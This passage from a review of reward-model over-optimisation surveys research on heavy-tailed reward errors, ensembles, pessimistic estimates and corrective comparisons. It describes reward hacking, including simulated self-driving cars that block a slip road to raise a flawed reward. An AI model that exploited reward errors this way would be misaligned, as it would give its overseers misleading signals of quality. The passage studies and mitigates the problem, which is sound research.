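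Kwa and colleagues state that the average utility in this example tends to zero as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better of the mediocre responses can pass the threshold with slightly smaller errors. Their conclusion still holds, since with independent errors the average would have risen without limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately Gaussian. One test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, but the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so rare inputs with extremely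 high rewards could still exist.

If reward models are light-tailed, independent errors can't explain the falling curves. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the errors depend on true utility, perhaps because responses with the largest errors have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiment may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

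In both *Chasing the Tail* and *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the harmful errors are those about the few responses with the highest scores, because optimisation selects them. In *Chasing the Tail*, these errors reverse the order of the best responses, so they depend on true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* relies on this kind of dependence to explain a fall in true quality when the errors are not heavy-tailed. It also shows that a few enormous errors can cancel the benefit of optimisation even when they are independent of quality.

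### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

One way to detect unreliable high scores is to train several reward models and see whether they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

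Suppose all five models give one response a score of 1, and give another response scores of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but its lowest score is 0, and its average minus half the variance is only 0.12. Both cautious rules therefore choose the first response, which scores 1 under each.

The researchers repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with open models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and in one version they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. With best-of-N, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Over-optimisation did not occur with the two cautious rules, but it did with simple averaging when the labels were noisy.

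In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and with a small KL penalty of 0.01 they prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. These gains came from models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. If the comparisons all favour long answers, the five models will probably share that preference, and the cautious rules will not detect the bias.

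A *pessimistic estimate* applies the same caution to uncertainty in a single fitted utility. It scores each option at the lowest utility that the comparisons leave plausible. If one option's estimate is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1 and another's is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.5, subtracting two standard errors gives 0.8 and 0.3, so the first option is chosen. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The maximum-likelihood reward converges to the true one, but a system trained on it can still fail. A system trained on the pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant options well enough.

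Pessimism can reject good options merely because few people have compared them, so it is most useful when the estimates lack a reliable prior.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-N by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each response's reward, which penalises unfamiliar responses. The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so no gold reward model was needed. As N increased, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy with the cautious version kept improving. Because these problems have clear answers, the result doesn't show that the method would correct a bias in human preferences.

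*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* adjusts the strength of the selection instead of the rewards. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the strength at which the true reward peaks. The paper reports better results than unadjusted selection, with little extra computation.

### Comparing the responses that optimisation finds

Cautious scoring avoids responses that the reward model may have overrated, but new comparisons can show whether those responses are good. The experiments with great pairs support collecting these comparisons among the best available responses. They also suggest that this takes fewer comparisons than collecting more pairs of ordinary responses, which is the case the √log M law covers. In the medical test, four well-chosen pairs per prompt raised the win rate from 21.7% to 34.4%.

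After each round of training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect comparisons between the optimised system's behaviour and that of a reference system, and use them to correct the reward. If the training has exploited an error in the reward, the exploit appears in the comparisons. They tested this on four simulated tasks: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world. In each one, the designer's original reward led to bad behaviour, such as self-driving cars blocking a slip road because this raised the average traffic speed.

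After two corrections, their method performed substantially better than the alternatives on three of the four tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. It also outperformed the reference system on all four, so the reference doesn't have to be very good. Training on the same comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gave less stable results and sometimes raised the reward for the reference system's mistakes. All the labels came from the true reward with Bradley-Terry noise, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of human bias either.

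The researchers then trained new systems on the corrected rewards for longer than during the correction process. Performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually declined on insulin dosing. The longer training presumably produced behaviour that none of the earlier comparisons covered, as in the Pong experiment, where all the comparisons came from the start of training.
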